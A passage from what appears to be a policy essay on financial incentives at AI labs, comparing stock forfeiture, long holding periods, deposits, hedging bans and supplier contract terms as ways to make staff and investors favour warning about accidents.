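A company could grant stock that staff lose if a serious accident happens within, say, five years. Staff would then lose more from an accident, but no more from a delay. As before, staff who hold stock gain financially from giving a warning only if the chance of an accident exceeds d/L, where d is the fall in the stock's value from a delay and L is the fall from an accident. Suppose a delay lowers the share price by 10% at first but by only 2% five years later, and an accident lowers it by 30%.

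| Stock design | Chance of an accident at which the stock starts to favor a warning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary stock, held only until shortly after an accident | 33% |
| Held for five years | 7% |
| Lost after an accident, otherwise sold early | 10% |
| Held for five years and lost after an accident | 2% |

In this example, the longer holding period helps more than the forfeiture because it removes most of the cost of a warning. This depends on the delay doing little lasting harm to the company. If a rival permanently took the company's customers during the delay, d would stay at 10% and five years of waiting would achieve little. Staff would also have to wait years for their money while competing labs let people sell.

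Forfeiture creates a worse problem when it covers everyone, because thousands of employees who would lose their stock after a confirmed accident would have a reason to help hide one or to argue that it was not serious. The company would therefore need an outside investigator to decide which accidents trigger forfeiture, and probably a smaller penalty for accidents that staff report promptly.

#### Deposits

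An engineer or a company can deposit money with a third party and get it back only if they keep their commitment. In Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak's model of sharecropping, poor tenants could not afford to lose enough for this to work well, but many staff at the leading labs could. A company might deposit $1 billion, which it would lose if it released a model before finishing its tests. This would deter an early release worth less than $1 billion to the company, but not a more valuable one.

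An engineer could use event contracts to hedge a deposit as cheaply as they could hedge a bonus, so the company would have to ban such bets too. It would also have to choose carefully who receives forfeited deposits. If the money went to the evaluators, they would profit by declaring that the company had broken its promise. If it went to a charity the engineer already supported, losing it would hurt less.

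### Matching remedies to positions

An employer's pay policy does not cover investors and lenders, so they need separate rules. Since 2019, some loan agreements have taken votes away from lenders whose hedges exceed their loans. An AI lab could put a similar term in its supplier contracts, barring suppliers from holding net short positions in its stock. The lab would have to rely largely on suppliers' own statements about their holdings, unless it could inspect their accounts.

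| Position | Most suitable remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company stock held by evaluators | Cash pay and a ban on buying the stock | Stock they already own, and loyalty to colleagues |
| Company stock held by other staff | Long holding periods | Rivals that let staff sell sooner |
| Stock that staff are about to sell | Preset sale plans | Cancelled plans |
| Private hedge of safety-linked pay | A hedging ban with account inspections | Accounts in other people's names |
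| Bet on a release or a broken promise | A ban on betting on the whole subject | Accounts in other people's names |
| Founders' and managers' stock | A veto over releases for people with no stake | Others may overrule or replace them |
| Stake in a rival lab | Stock without votes | Influence through supply contracts |
| Supplier's or lender's hedge | A contract term against net short positions | Hidden positions |
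| Losses limited by law | Punitive damages for smaller accidents | Limits on such awards in US law |
| Safety funder's AI stock | Gradual sale, with grants decided by people who do not manage the endowment | Less money if AI stocks rise |
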